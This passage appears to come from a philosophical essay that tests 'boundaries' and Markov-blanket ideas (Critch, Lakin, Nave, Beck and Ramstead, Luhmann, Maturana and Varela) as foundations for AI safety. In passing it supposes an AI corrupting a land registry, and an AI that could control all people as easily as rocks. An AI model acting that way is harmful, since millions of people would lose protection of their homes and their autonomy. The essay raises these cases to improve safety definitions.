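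The surgeon would have to know that the patient counts for more than the tumour. One possible ranking comes from Levin, who measures a self by the scale of the goals it can pursue, though he proposes this for comparing minds, not for deciding whom to save. A bacterium follows a local trail of sugar, a rat can't plan for what will happen two months from now in the next town, and a human being can work for the future of the planet. On this scale the patient easily outranks the tumour, but an oil company with a fifty-year plan would also outrank a newborn baby, which is a good reason not to use the scale to decide whom to save.

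Critch's definition covers all living systems, but his hopes for AI mostly concern humanity. This narrower focus probably reflects an ordinary moral judgement about people. Stating that judgement openly would be better than letting readers assume that the biology justifies it.

### Who does the guarding

A cell repairs its own membrane, which encourages the idea that people defend their own boundaries. Lakin has said that we recognise another sovereign agent by being unable to control it. A person is harder to control than a rock, which we can control easily.

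This test of sovereignty is risky for an AI to use. Babies and people under anaesthetic already fail it, and a sufficiently capable AI might find all people as easy to control as rocks. Everyone would then fail the test when they most needed protection.

Many human boundaries depend on protection from outside the person. The bank's software, the courts and the police keep thieves out of your bank account, even while you sleep. Cells can need outside help too. A cell infected with a virus may depend on immune cells from elsewhere in the body to contain the infection. Lakin allows for outside help in an example where a government enforces a contract between a doctor and a patient, but the picture of a self-defending membrane makes such help look optional.

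The difference affects what an AI has to leave alone. Suppose an AI corrupts a country's land registry. It hasn't touched anyone or entered anyone's house, but millions of people can no longer prove they own their homes. An AI that treated boundaries as skins might detect no violation. To protect these people, it would have to count the registry and the courts as part of what maintains their boundaries.

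### A membrane that lasts ten minutes

Cells continually replace their membranes, pulling pieces inward and fusing new ones onto the surface, although we tend to imagine a membrane as a fixed surface whose contents change. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* uses this turnover to crawl, and by one estimate it replaces its whole membrane every four to ten minutes. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, by the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), argues against the fixed picture and observes that Karl Friston used to contrast the cell membrane, the standard example of a Markov blanket in biology, with a candle flame. Friston said that a flame can't have a blanket because its particles are in constant flux, but so are a membrane's molecules.

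If a blanket consists of particular molecules, it falls apart long before the organism dies. One could instead define it by role, as whatever molecules are at the edge now. Nave accepts that such a description might capture something real. But one would first have to distinguish the organism's lasting organisation from the molecules passing through it, and it is then unclear what the blanket adds. A modeller who wants only a useful simplification can ignore turnover when studying body temperature. Nave thinks a general theory of life can't ignore it, because turnover distinguishes organisms from machines.

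Nave's deeper objection is that a blanket doesn't represent how a cell's membrane depends on the cell's activity. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam influence each other through it, and the beam is still there when the clocks run down. A blanket describes this arrangement well because it shows how a structure limits what the parts can do. In a cell, the activity also rebuilds the membrane, which disappears if the activity stops. Nave has since developed the argument in the book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which according to New Books Network presents organisms as inherently unstable and continually producing themselves through metabolism.

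Beck and Ramstead cite the book among the criticisms they try to answer. They attribute the problem to an older habit of assigning blankets to fixed components, and note that their own algorithm succeeds with the flame on the fuse, something that supposedly couldn't have a blanket. They also define a blanket over a system's whole path through time, so the system doesn't have to settle into a steady pattern. They believe this resolves the debate.

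A moving blanket does resolve part of the problem. A flame replaces its material even faster than a slime mould, so turnover alone evidently doesn't rule out a useful moving blanket. But following an edge doesn't explain why the edge exists. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their model treats the movement of the labels as separate from the large-scale behaviour of the objects, which leaves out the dependence Nave describes. As a result, when the algorithm stops receiving data, its labels soon approach guesswork. Beck and Ramstead say the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction and plan to fix this in later work.

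This limitation matters for safety because an AI has to judge its actions in advance. An AI that can follow a membrane but can't predict how the cell rebuilds it may not discover that it has blocked the rebuilding until the membrane fails. Critch's definition allows for turnover, since his boundary can be a role that different molecules fill. But clause (d) requires self-maintenance, not self-production, so it covers only part of what Nave thinks is distinctive about life.

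Lakin doubts the fixed surface for a different reason, suspecting that the real structure is more continuous than "membrane" suggests. Replying to a reader who asked where the boundary of consciousness lies, Lakin described a landscape in which closely connected things lie near each other and the height of the ground shows how much they can sense and control one another. Your brain and arm would be on a very high peak, with your note-taking app somewhere down the slope. You could cut out one hill and call it Bob, but you would lose a lot of detail. Lakin keeps the word "membrane" for now because it is a convenient anchor.

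That is a substantial concession, because a rule against crossing a membrane needs a definite line and a gradual boundary doesn't supply one. Someone has to decide how far Bob's protection extends, for example whether deleting his notes is more like damaging his property or his memory. People already make such decisions in law, and can make them differently for different purposes.

### Is a country alive?

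Critch's examples of boundaries run from cell membranes to national borders, so his vocabulary makes it easy to treat countries as living systems. A reader of Lakin's post on terminology noticed a resemblance to the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who applied self-production to society in *Social Systems* (1984). For Luhmann, a social system consists of communications that give rise to more communications. For example, a court's judgment leads to an appeal, which leads to another judgment that later courts cite. The legal system maintains its boundary by distinguishing legal communications from all others, so it needs no physical edge. Luhmann places human beings, including their bodies and thoughts, in the social system's environment.

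Maturana and Varela didn't fully agree about whether human societies are autopoietic, and at first they left the question open. Varela later argued against calling societies autopoietic in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), because he thought autopoiesis requires a network that literally produces its components and a boundary in physical space. A firm might be autonomous, in the sense that its activities sustain and regulate one another, but Varela thought that calling it autopoietic confused autonomy with autopoiesis.

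Maturana allowed a closer connection but kept living people at the centre. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he describes a society as a medium in which its members carry on their own self-production. He later objected to Luhmann's theory, arguing that human beings, rather than other communications, produce communications.

Varela's distinction seems the right one for a workplace. A company recruits people, trains them and replaces them when they leave, so it maintains itself roughly as a server with a monitoring program does. But it doesn't produce its employees, and they have lives outside it. We can explain why an AI should respect a company's trade secrets by pointing to contracts and the people who would lose money. Calling the company alive adds nothing to that explanation, and might suggest that the company has a claim to survive after it stops being useful to anyone.

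For a country, the mistake could be worse. Suppose a government blocks foreign news and lets information in only through a state broadcaster. If we take the country as the system and the broadcaster as its passive boundary (its perceptions), censorship reduces infiltration and so improves the boundary by Critch's measure, while a citizen who picks up a foreign radio station counts as a leak. Luhmann's version doesn't help the citizen either, because it doesn't treat citizens as part of the social system.

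Critch plainly doesn't want AI to enforce censorship, and he could reply that each citizen has a boundary too. But then the AI needs a reason to put the citizen's boundary before the country's. The body is a bad model for that priority, because we routinely sacrifice cells to save a patient. Maturana and Varela denied that biology can justify treating individuals as dispensable for the good of society. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) they added that an organism's cells exist for the organism, whereas a human society exists for its members.
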